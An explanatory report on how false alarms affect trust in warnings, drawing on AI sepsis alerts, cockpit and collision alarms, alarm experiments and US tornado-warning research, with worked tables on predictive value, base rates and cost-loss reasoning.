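# How False Alarms and Well-Meant Deception Affect Trust in Warnings from AI Systems

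## How warnings fail and how the failures are counted

A warning system watches for signs of danger and alerts someone when it finds them. Smoke detectors and storm sirens do this, as do a growing number of AI systems, which warn nurses about sepsis, programmers about software flaws and schools about possible weapons. Most of these systems are warning channels, meaning that they alert the same people repeatedly, so each alert affects how people receive the next. A false alarm in a warning channel takes up someone's time and may also make that person slower or less willing to respond when the danger is real. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, and trace the term to *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book on false alarms by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. This report covers warnings that AI systems give to people, not public warnings about the dangers of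 AI.

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment is important. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where an AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis after she arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. Protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start them. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not keeping up and that a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

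Either choice could have harmed Hart's patient. Withholding treatment for sepsis can kill a patient, and the standard treatment could have seriously harmed this one even if the alert was correct. Scientific American does not report whether she had sepsis. Most alerts involve a milder version of the same choice, which staff face many times a shift. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which pulls them away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

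### Four outcomes and three measures

A detector either warns or stays silent, and the danger is either present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below shows them for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each health system chooses the score that triggers an alert. The counts come from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which covers 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area and uses a threshold of 25. Clinicians could not see the model's output during the study. The two figures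 in the right-hand column are calculated from the percentages in that paper.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 650 | False alarm: about 3,830 |
| **Silence** | Miss: 399 | Correct silence: about 27,070 |

Three measures come out of this table:

- Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that prove true: hits divided by all warnings. Here it is 650 out of about 4,480, or 14.5%.
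- The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that prove false: false alarms divided by all warnings. Here it is about 85.5%, and it always equals one minus the positive predictive value.
- The false alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which the detector warns anyway: false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct silences. Here it is about 12.4%.

The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse, and some papers use "false alarm rate" for the ratio. This model wrongly flagged about one in eight patients without sepsis (the rate), but about six of every seven patients it flagged did not have sepsis (the ratio). People who receive the warnings experience the ratio, because they don't notice when the model correctly gives no warning.

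The number of false alerts for each true one also depends on what is counted. The table counts each hospitalization once, however many times the score crossed the threshold. Tuttle and colleagues also analyzed the same stays hour by hour, taking the highest score of the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began within the next eight. The positive predictive value by the hour was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six when they counted by hospitalization. A nurse who receives every alert probably sees a ratio closer to the hourly figure, although many hospitals let staff mute repeat alerts for a while.

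### Moving the threshold

A hospital that finds this burden too high can raise the threshold, but then it will miss more cases of sepsis. Aviation alerts involve the same tradeoff. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a simulated cockpit display with an alert for aircraft on a conflicting course. Each set of 80 passing aircraft contained 46 real conflicts. Lowering the alert's threshold reduced missed conflicts from 10 to 4 but increased false alarms from 10 to 16.

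Both thresholds produced 20 errors, but in different mixes of misses and false alarms. Designers usually set the threshold low because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better detector, with better data or a better way of interpreting it.

Even at the low threshold, 42 of the 58 alerts in this experiment (about 72%) were true. That is a much better record than the sepsis model's, in large part because more than half of the aircraft were in conflict, and dangers are seldom that common outside the laboratory.

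### Why rare dangers produce mostly false warnings

Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangers and wrongly flags 5% of safe cases, both far better than the sepsis model's figures. It checks two sets of 100,000 cases. The base rate, which is the share of cases where danger is present, is 1 in 1,000 in the first set and 1 in 10 in the second.

| | Danger in 1 case in 1,000 | Danger in 1 case in 10 |
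|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 100 | 10,000 |
| Hits (99% of dangerous cases) | 99 | 9,900 |
| Safe cases | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| False alarms (5% of safe cases) | 4,995 | 4,500 |
| All warnings | 5,094 | 14,400 |
| Positive predictive value | about 2% | about 69% |

The detector is identical in both columns. What changes is the supply of safe cases relative to dangerous ones: when danger is rare, 5% of a huge number swamps 99% of a tiny one. In general, if *h* is the share of dangers caught, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

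positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The formula also shows that when dangers are rare, warnings become more reliable mainly by reducing false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, catching every danger instead of 99% of them adds only one hit per 100,000 cases and barely changes the share of warnings that are true. For half of the warnings to be true, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.1%. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

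Wong and colleagues tested the Epic model in four US health systems, setting the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The false alarm rate was 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University in Portland. Yet a larger share of the warnings were true in Portland (26% against 20%), because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients there (6.4% against 1.8%). A hospital therefore needs to know its own base rate, as well as a detector's hit rate and false alarm rate, to work out what share of its warnings will be false.

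### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on a warning, as when a nurse starts sepsis treatment because the system flagged a patient. Reliance is treating the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, as when a nurse stops looking for signs of sepsis in patients without a flag. Meyer had suggested the distinction earlier, after an experiment with students, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001).

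The two-by-two table shows why false alarms and misses should damage different responses. Someone who has received a warning is in the top row, where the outcome is either a hit or a false alarm. That person needs to know the positive predictive value, which false alarms lower. Someone who has heard nothing is in the bottom row, with either a miss or a correct silence. The relevant figure is then the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct, and it falls as misses increase. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) states that an ideal user's compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value and their reliance only on the negative one.

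False alarms and misses should also affect behavior differently. False alarms should make people respond late or not at all, while misses should make them check the raw information themselves, which takes attention away from their other work. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) lays out this reasoning, though its experiment found that false alarms hurt reliance too.

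The imaginary detector above shows that the two responses can reasonably differ greatly. When danger is present in 1 case in 1,000, the detector stays silent in about 94,900 of every 100,000 cases and is wrong in only one of those cases. A user would be right to rely almost completely on its silence while doubting any particular warning.

### When a warning is worth acting on

A warning that is usually false can still be worth following if the precaution is minor and the danger severe. Meteorologists express this with the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this ratio to the fable. If the precaution costs *C*, the danger would cause a loss *L*, and the probability of danger is *p*, then acting costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, while doing nothing costs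 *pL* on average. A person should therefore act when *pL* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*L*.

Roulston and Smith estimate that the villagers' precaution costs $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and that the potential loss is $600 (three sheep at $200 each), which gives a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The boy should therefore shout whenever he believes the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If his estimates are sound, as many as 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. (Roulston and Smith call this figure the "false alarm rate"; here it is called the false alarm ratio.) The villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith go on to model users who also comply less as false alarms mount.

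Applying the rule to the Boston figures shows roughly when a sepsis alert is useful. About 1.5% of unflagged patients had sepsis, compared with 14.5% of flagged ones, so the alert should change a decision only when the precaution's cost-loss ratio lies between those two numbers. A precaution with a lower ratio is worth taking for every patient, and one with a higher ratio is not worth taking because of the alert alone. An extra blood test may well fall within the range. Rapid fluids for a patient on dialysis probably fall above it because they are dangerous to her, which is one way of putting Hart's objection. The rule is only approximate here, since it assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss, which no sepsis treatment does.

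### Four kinds of false warning

The calculations so far treat all false alarms alike. The person who receives a false alarm experiences it as an alert with no visible danger, and that experience can have at least four different causes.

One kind of false alarm is a plain error. Sensor noise, a software fault, or the model's misreading of the evidence triggers a warning when nothing in the situation justifies one.

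A nuisance alert, by contrast, is technically correct but requires no action from the person who gets it. Nurses at UC Davis Health in California got similar alerts from BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that the device flagged changes without giving specifics and that she often checked on its alarms and found nothing. The hospital piloted the device for about a year and decided not to adopt it.

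How people respond to an alert seems to depend a good deal on whether they can see the reason for it. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with 64 drivers in a simulator. Two of the groups had collision alarms with the same poor record, in which only 5 of 17 alarms marked a critical event. For one group, the other 12 came at random. For the other group, they came with visible events, such as a vehicle parking, that drivers could understand but did not need help with. Lees and Lee call these "unnecessary alarms". The random alarms lowered trust and compliance, while the unnecessary alarms supported both. The groups were small and the alarms were far more frequent than on real roads, but the result suggests that trust and compliance depend on more than the false alarm ratio.

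An honest warning can also describe a real risk that does not materialize. If the shepherd boy shouts whenever there is a 20% chance of a wolf, and his estimates are perfect, no wolf will come after about four in five of his shouts. He has made no mistake in those cases. Only over a long record could anyone tell whether his estimates were off, by comparing how often wolves came with how often he expected them.

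Deliberate exaggeration differs from all of these because someone knows that the message overstates the risk. Suppose a model correctly estimates a patient's risk at 10%, but a designer has the screen show 40% so that the patient will agree to a test. The designer, not the model, has introduced the falsehood. This is called benevolent deception when it is meant to benefit the person misled. Using a low warning threshold doesn't require deception, since a system can warn at a 10% risk and still report the risk as 10%.

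Recipients often can't tell these cases apart. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 804 people in US counties that had recently had a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked them to describe a false alarm. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen. Another 35% described a warning without just cause, with answers ranging from a spotter's honest mistake to "they lied to us". The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, and 74% of its tornado warnings over five years met that definition. The Service has no formal way of telling the public afterward that a warning was false, or why, so people have to guess the reason.

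## Laboratory alarms with known error rates

When people ignore an alarm at work, it is hard to tell whether they do so because of earlier false alarms or because they are busy. In a laboratory, researchers can set the share of true alarms and see how responses change. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an urgent one.

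About 90% of the students responded to some alarms and not others, at a rate close to the share they expected to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching. For example, a person who matches responds to about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter are true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the paper, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

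### Why matching is a poor strategy

Suppose 80 alarms sound and 20 of them are true, but the person hearing them cannot tell which. Responding costs $1, and missing a real danger costs $10.

| Strategy | Responses | Real dangers missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to every alarm | 80 | 0 | $80 |
| Match (respond to 20 at random) | 20 | 15 | $170 |
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 20 | $200 |

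Matching leads to more than twice the losses of responding every time. The 20 responses coincide with true alarms no more often than chance, so only 5 are useful and 15 real dangers go unanswered.

Matching is also the wrong choice when misses are cheap. If a missed danger cost only $2, ignoring every alarm would cost $40, matching $50 and responding to everything $80. In general, if someone responds to a share *r* of the alarms, the average cost per alarm is *rC* + (1 − *r*)*pL*, where *C*, *L* and *p* are defined as in the cost-loss rule. This is a straight line in *r*, so the cheapest choice is to respond to every alarm if *p* is above the cost-loss ratio and to none if it is below. Responding to only some alarms makes sense if the person has other evidence about which ones are true, but the table assumes that they have none.

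### Slower responses

People can also respond late to an alarm they doubt. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) timed participants' responses to warnings during a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties for accurate tracking and quick responses. Responses were fast when most warnings were true and mostly slow when few were. When the share of true warnings was in between, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, so an average would have described hardly any actual responses.

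Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that in tests by Getty and colleagues, responses were mostly fast when at least 39% of warnings were true and mostly slow when only 25% were, the lowest share tested.

Getty and colleagues concluded that their participants' strategies were close to optimal for the payoffs. When three warnings in four are false, finishing the current task before responding can be the better choice. The turning point of 25% to 39% is therefore unlikely to be a fixed limit of people's patience with false alarms, since a larger penalty for late responses should have lowered it.

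### Alarms that nobody could check

Getty's participants responded almost optimally, unlike Bliss's students. Manzey and colleagues examined individual behavior more closely in four experiments with 256 participants.

In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. A detector inspected containers of product and showed a red light when it classified one as faulty. The student then decided whether to send that container for rework, while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. In every group, the detector caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the base rate of faults differed between groups. It ranged from 5% to 81%, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. Students practiced with feedback, and then the researchers showed them the detector's record. Students earned two points for each correct decision and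 lost two for each wrong one, whether they missed a fault or sent a good container for rework.

With equal penalties, the best strategy is to respond to every alarm when more than half are true and to none when fewer than half are. The group averages looked more like probability matching. For example, where 10% of alarms were true, students responded to about 16% of them by the second block of trials. But individual students varied widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to every one. When 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all of them.

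Even the students with mixed responses mostly did not match their response rate to the share of true alarms. They responded to 66% of alarms when half were true and 84% when 70% were. When 30% were true, they responded to 47% on average, which Manzey and colleagues treat as consistent with matching, but that comparison included only five students and is weak evidence. Meyer similarly found in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* that participants kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Manzey and colleagues suspect their students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and settled on a compromise.

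So a group's average can equal the share of true alarms even when few of its members are matching. Averaging can't explain Bliss's 90%, though, because that figure counts individuals. It isn't clear why the two experiments differ so much, but the setup evidently matters. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's later review of his own experiments, in which up to 52% of participants responded all-or-none when they could not check the alarm, compared with at most 12% when they could.

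Students in the groups with the fewest true alarms completed more supply orders, because they ignored alarms and spent less time on the detector. Ignoring alarms was sensible given the points on offer, but it would be a dangerous habit in a real plant, where a missed fault can do far more harm than an unnecessary check.

### Alarms that people could check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image of the container's heat distribution before deciding. The image was always accurate, but checking it kept them from their other task for about eight seconds. Manzey and colleagues expected students to check most when half of the alarms were true and to stop checking when nearly all were false.

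The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90% true alarms. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true only 10% or 30% of the time, just two ignored more than half of them in the second block. Students made correct decisions about 98% of alarms when 10% were true, but only 87% when 90% were true, because students with the better detector often accepted its alarms without checking.

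Students who faced a 10% chance of reworking a good container usually complied with the alarm, but those who faced a 10% chance of letting a bad one through usually checked, even though the penalty was the same. This caution reduced their other work. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

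The third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. Its 60 students checked slightly less, but only three of them ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth experiment returned to the shorter check and gave another 60 students a third task, which had a larger effect. When only 10% of alarms were true, students ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking remained the main response.

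The experiments suggest that people tolerate a very poor alarm if they can quickly check whether it is right and have time to do so. Comparisons between the experiments are less reliable than comparisons within them because different students took part each time. The check also showed for certain whether the alarm was right, which a second look at a patient or a radar screen often doesn't.

Schuler's 2024 University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, supports the general pattern with a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. Compliance without checking rose with the share of true alarms (a regression slope of 0.74), while checking became less common as the alarms improved. Schuler also ran an experiment in which 125 participants got feedback after each trial, and their behavior moved toward the theoretical optimum over time. This gives some reason to think that matching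 is a habit people can unlearn when they see the results of their decisions.

### The 70% threshold

Engineers often want a single figure for how accurate an aid has to be. The one they most often cite comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, which drew 35 data points from 20 studies. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain how Wickens and Dixon arrived at it. (They count 16 studies that met the criteria.)

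Wickens and Dixon included only studies that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one. The participants had to know that the aid made mistakes and have access to all the raw data it used. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. They gave a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels of accuracy. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all its judgments that were correct. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75%.

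The threshold is therefore the point where an aid stops improving the joint performance of person and machine. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on the aid below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it.

An aid can meet the 70% reliability threshold even if fewer than 70% of its warnings are true, because reliability also counts correct silences, which are numerous when danger is rare. In the Boston study by Tuttle and colleagues, the Epic sepsis model was right for roughly 87% of hospitalizations, although about six in seven of its warnings were false. A model that never warned anyone would have been right for about 97%. In one visual search experiment reviewed by Rein and colleagues, only 23% of the aid's alerts were true, but students still did much better with the aid than without it.

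The figure is also uncertain. Scoring by statistical significance counts a tiny improvement in a large study as a success but not a large improvement in a small study. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes, which measure how far apart the results were, for 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero benefit at 65% true alerts, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between the share of true alerts and the benefit of the aid.

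More troubling, all nine comparisons in which people did worse with an aid came from two studies by Wickens and Dixon's research group, which used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point. The threshold is best read as a rough finding about a few flight simulations and is a poor basis for deciding how many false warnings nurses or pilots will tolerate.

### Whether false alarms damage trust in silence

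In one of those two studies, Dixon and colleagues examined compliance and reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching a gauge for failures, which took some mental arithmetic to detect. A quarter had no aid. The others each had one of three aids that announced failures, and the researchers told them whether to expect errors and of which kind. The table gives each aid's record over 80 trials and students' average response time when it correctly announced a failure.

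| Aid | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.37 seconds |

Both imperfect aids were 60% reliable, but false alarms did more damage than misses. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as those with the perfect aid, probably because they looked at the gauge first. They were even slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials. Students with the miss-prone aid complied with its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid did.

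Surprisingly, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid even when no alarm was sounding. The aid never missed a failure, so they could have trusted its silence and given all their attention to the joystick. Their worse tracking suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The frequent alarms may have disrupted the tracking, or students may have checked the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm. False alarms are also easy to notice, and they may have convinced students that the aid was unreliable even when it was silent.

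Other experiments suggest the opposite. In the chemical plant experiment, the students with the highest share of false alarms trusted silence most. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered their cockpit alert's threshold, which added false alerts, student pilots complied less but did better on their tracking task. But in both experiments, silence was also more often correct in the conditions with more false alarms, which could have hidden a smaller harm from the false alarms themselves. Dixon and colleagues ran a cleaner test because they held misses at zero, but they had only about eight students per group.

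### What people will pay for a warning

An economic experiment found the same spillover even though no alarms interrupted the participants. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) gave 207 participants $25 each and told them the chance that a computer would draw a black ball, which would cost them $20. Participants could protect themselves for $5. Before deciding, they received a hint about the ball's color from a source whose error rates they knew.

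When the source was always honest, 5% of participants bought protection after a hint that the ball was white. Other sources sometimes wrongly announced a black ball, but their white hints were always correct. Even so, 28% of participants bought protection after a white hint from one of these sources. On average, they also said there was a 21% chance that the ball was black, when the chance was zero. Fatigue and distraction can't explain this. The participants seem to have judged the source unreliable and distrusted everything it told them.

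Ugarov and colleagues also asked how much participants would pay for a warning. A warning's value depends on the base rate. If the chance of a black ball is 10% and the loss is $20, the cheapest policy without a warning is to go unprotected and lose $2 on average. A perfect warning would reduce this to 50 cents, because participants would buy the $5 protection one time in ten, so it is worth $1.50. A warning that never misses but also sounds in a third of the safe cases is worth nothing, because it sounds 40% of the time and someone who obeys it spends $2 on average. One in four of these warnings is true, which equals the cost-loss ratio of $5 to $20.

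Participants did not adjust enough for this. When the chance of loss was 10% or 20%, they offered about 61 cents too much, on average, for warnings whose only errors were false alarms. At 30% or 50% they offered about 44 cents too little, though the evidence for that is weaker. Neither attitudes to risk nor mistakes in updating probabilities fully explained the pattern. It fits best with the explanation that people treated false alarms and missed losses as the same defect and overlooked how likely a loss was. If hospitals and schools buy warning systems in this way, they will tend to overpay for ones that overwhelm their staff with false alarms.

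### Students and professionals

One fair objection is that a student clicking on containers for a few euros has little in common with a nurse or an air traffic controller, and Manzey and colleagues raise much of this themselves. Responding to an alarm in their plant took one click, whereas real responses often take a lot of work, so their results may have overestimated how readily people comply with good alarms. They also penalized a miss no more heavily than a false alarm, which may have encouraged students to ignore bad alarms. These two problems bias the results in opposite directions, so there is no simple correction.

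Some experiments used professionals. One in Rein and colleagues' review tested certified air traffic controllers with two imperfect aids. An aid that was right 75% of the time, and whose errors were all false alarms, moderately improved their performance. An aid that was right 67% of the time, and whose errors were all misses, made almost no difference. These results are compatible with those from students, but they also suggest that false alarms are not always the more harmful error.

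The exact percentages should not be applied to a hospital ward or a cockpit. The effects of workload and of being able to check an alarm seem more likely to hold there, because they come from limits on time and attention that professionals share. These experiments can't reproduce long exposure. The students in the simulated chemical plant spent less than an hour with their detector, and nobody there had ever been hurt because someone ignored it.

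## Storm and flood warnings to the public

People in tornado country get warnings through the same channel for decades, and some of the tornadoes are deadly. Researchers can therefore study the effects of long exposure to false alarms about a real danger, which they can't do in a laboratory. The US National Weather Service issues roughly 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from its parent agency, NOAA. Most are false alarms, but researchers disagree about whether the false alarms make people less likely to take shelter.

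### How many tornado warnings are false

In recent years, the false alarm ratio for tornado warnings has probably been a little below the older five-year figure of 74%. The Service met its goal of 71% or less in 9 of the 12 fiscal years from 2011 to 2022, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commerce Department's inspector general. At 71%, about 2,060 of the 2,900 warnings a year would be false alarms.

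The Service scores its warnings by comparing them with spotters' reports and surveys of storm damage. Warnings used to cover whole counties, but since October 2007 each has covered the likely path of a storm. A warning counts as a hit if a tornado occurs anywhere in that area, though most people there may still see nothing. This is especially so because about 1,170 of the 1,400 tornadoes reported in an average year fall into the two weakest categories. A correct warning is also recorded as a false alarm if a brief tornado crosses empty country and nobody can confirm it.

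Residents define "false alarm" more loosely than officials do. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites interviews in the southern US in which people called any watch, warning or siren without a clear tornado a false alarm. (A watch means only that conditions favor tornadoes.) In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, about 7% of people took "false alarm" to mean a malfunction or a siren test, and 2% said a tornado warning could never be a false alarm. A household's count of false alarms can therefore differ a lot from the official count.

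The recent improvement in the false alarm ratio seems to have come from forecasters raising their threshold for issuing a warning after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including one that devastated Joplin, Missouri. Bewley and colleagues take this explanation from *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018). False alarms fell slightly, but more tornadoes arrived without a warning and people had less time to shelter. The Service has since fallen short of its goals of detecting 72% of tornadoes and giving 13 minutes' notice. Some misses may have other causes. In spring 2026, two tornado outbreaks surprised forecasters after staffing cuts had forced the Service to drop early morning weather balloon launches, as Morris (2026) reports in *Tornado outbreaks catch forecasters by surprise after National Weather Service cuts*.

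Raising the threshold for issuing warnings reduces false alarms but misses more storms and floods. This could protect more people overall if false alarms make the public much less likely to act on warnings. If false alarms barely affect compliance, the higher threshold adds misses with little benefit.

### Four studies with conflicting results

Four studies provide most of the evidence on tornado false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied deaths and injuries. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, asked people how they would respond to an imagined warning. Trainor and colleagues and Lim and colleagues asked people how they had responded to real ones.

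| Study | Sample | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Ripberger and colleagues | 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, 2012 | Perceived errors | Trust and intended response | Less trust, and so less intention to act, among people who perceived more errors |
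| Trainor and colleagues | 804 people after 17 weather events, 2008–2010 | Actual county ratio and perceived frequency | Reported response to a recent event | Less action where the actual ratio was higher; no effect of perceived frequency |
| Lim and colleagues | About 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states, 2016 | Actual county ratio and perceived frequency | Remembered response to a past alert | No effect of the actual ratio; more action among people who perceived more false alarms |

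Simmons and Sutter used regression to compare tornadoes in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size, and concluded that the Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

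These results matter most for policy because they concern deaths rather than opinions, but they are indirect. Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether anyone heard a warning or ignored it. In its response to Bewley and colleagues, NOAA also notes that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, so a few events can strongly affect the estimate. Bewley and colleagues found that false alarm ratios vary widely among the Service's local offices, even where tornadoes are about equally common. They could not determine why, but mention training and staffing as possible reasons. An office with those problems might issue more false alarms and also give people less useful warnings. Its false alarm ratio would then predict deaths even if the false alarms did not cause them.

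Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the warning system made more errors, whether false alarms or misses, trusted the Weather Service less. People who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. The data came from a September 2012 internet survey, which the researchers matched to the Service's warning records. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) had described the survey in a conference paper of the same title. The main weakness is that the survey measured what people said they would do, and saying so is easier than waking their children or leaving a mobile home at night.

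Trainor and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior. They telephoned people within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. After adjusting for age, family circumstances, trust and other factors, they found that people were less likely to act where a larger share of past warnings had been false (the false alarm ratio). Their coefficients imply that a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. People's own ratings of how often false alarms occurred did not predict what they did. Trainor and colleagues call this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false alarm ratio and protective behavior, and they urge caution in interpreting it.

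Lim and colleagues found no such link in a larger sample. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether they remembered taking action after an alert. But people who thought false alarms were more frequent were more likely to have acted. Each 10-point increase in perceived frequency, on a 100-point scale, was associated with about 8% higher odds of action. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said they would be more critical of them and 38% said they would second-guess them. People also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Lim and colleagues conclude that forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning should issue it.

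### What residents believe about the ratio

People seem to perceive far fewer false alarms than official records show. Lim and colleagues' participants rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 out of 100 in two of the surveys and 36 in the other two, while the actual false alarm ratio in their counties averaged 87% to 88%. The correlation between ratings and actual ratios was close to zero. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the actual ratio in most areas was above 50%. People who trusted their local forecasters reported fewer false alarms, and trust predicted these ratings better than the official record did.

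Part of this gap probably arises because both surveys asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings proved false. Someone who gets two tornado warnings a year, both false, could reasonably say that false alarms are rare. People in Lim and colleagues' surveys also rated the accuracy of alerts at about 65 out of 100, which suggests that they think warnings are more accurate than the official record shows. But they may have counted a warning as accurate if a bad storm came, with or without a tornado. Residents probably underestimate the share of warnings that are false, but these surveys can't show by how much.

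People are unlikely to know the false alarm ratio. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had averaged about 12.6 tornado warnings over five years, and fewer than two would have preceded a confirmed tornado. With 12 warnings, one more confirmed tornado lowers the ratio from 92% to 83%. A resident would have to notice that tornado, wherever in the county it landed, and remember it years later. Students in laboratory experiments, by contrast, hear dozens of alarms in an hour, and the researchers often tell them the detector's record.

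False alarms seem to matter more when people can more easily follow a forecaster's record. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024) describes an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which people spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. People whose forecasts were prone to false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more protection regardless of the forecast, because they had stopped trusting predictions of safety.

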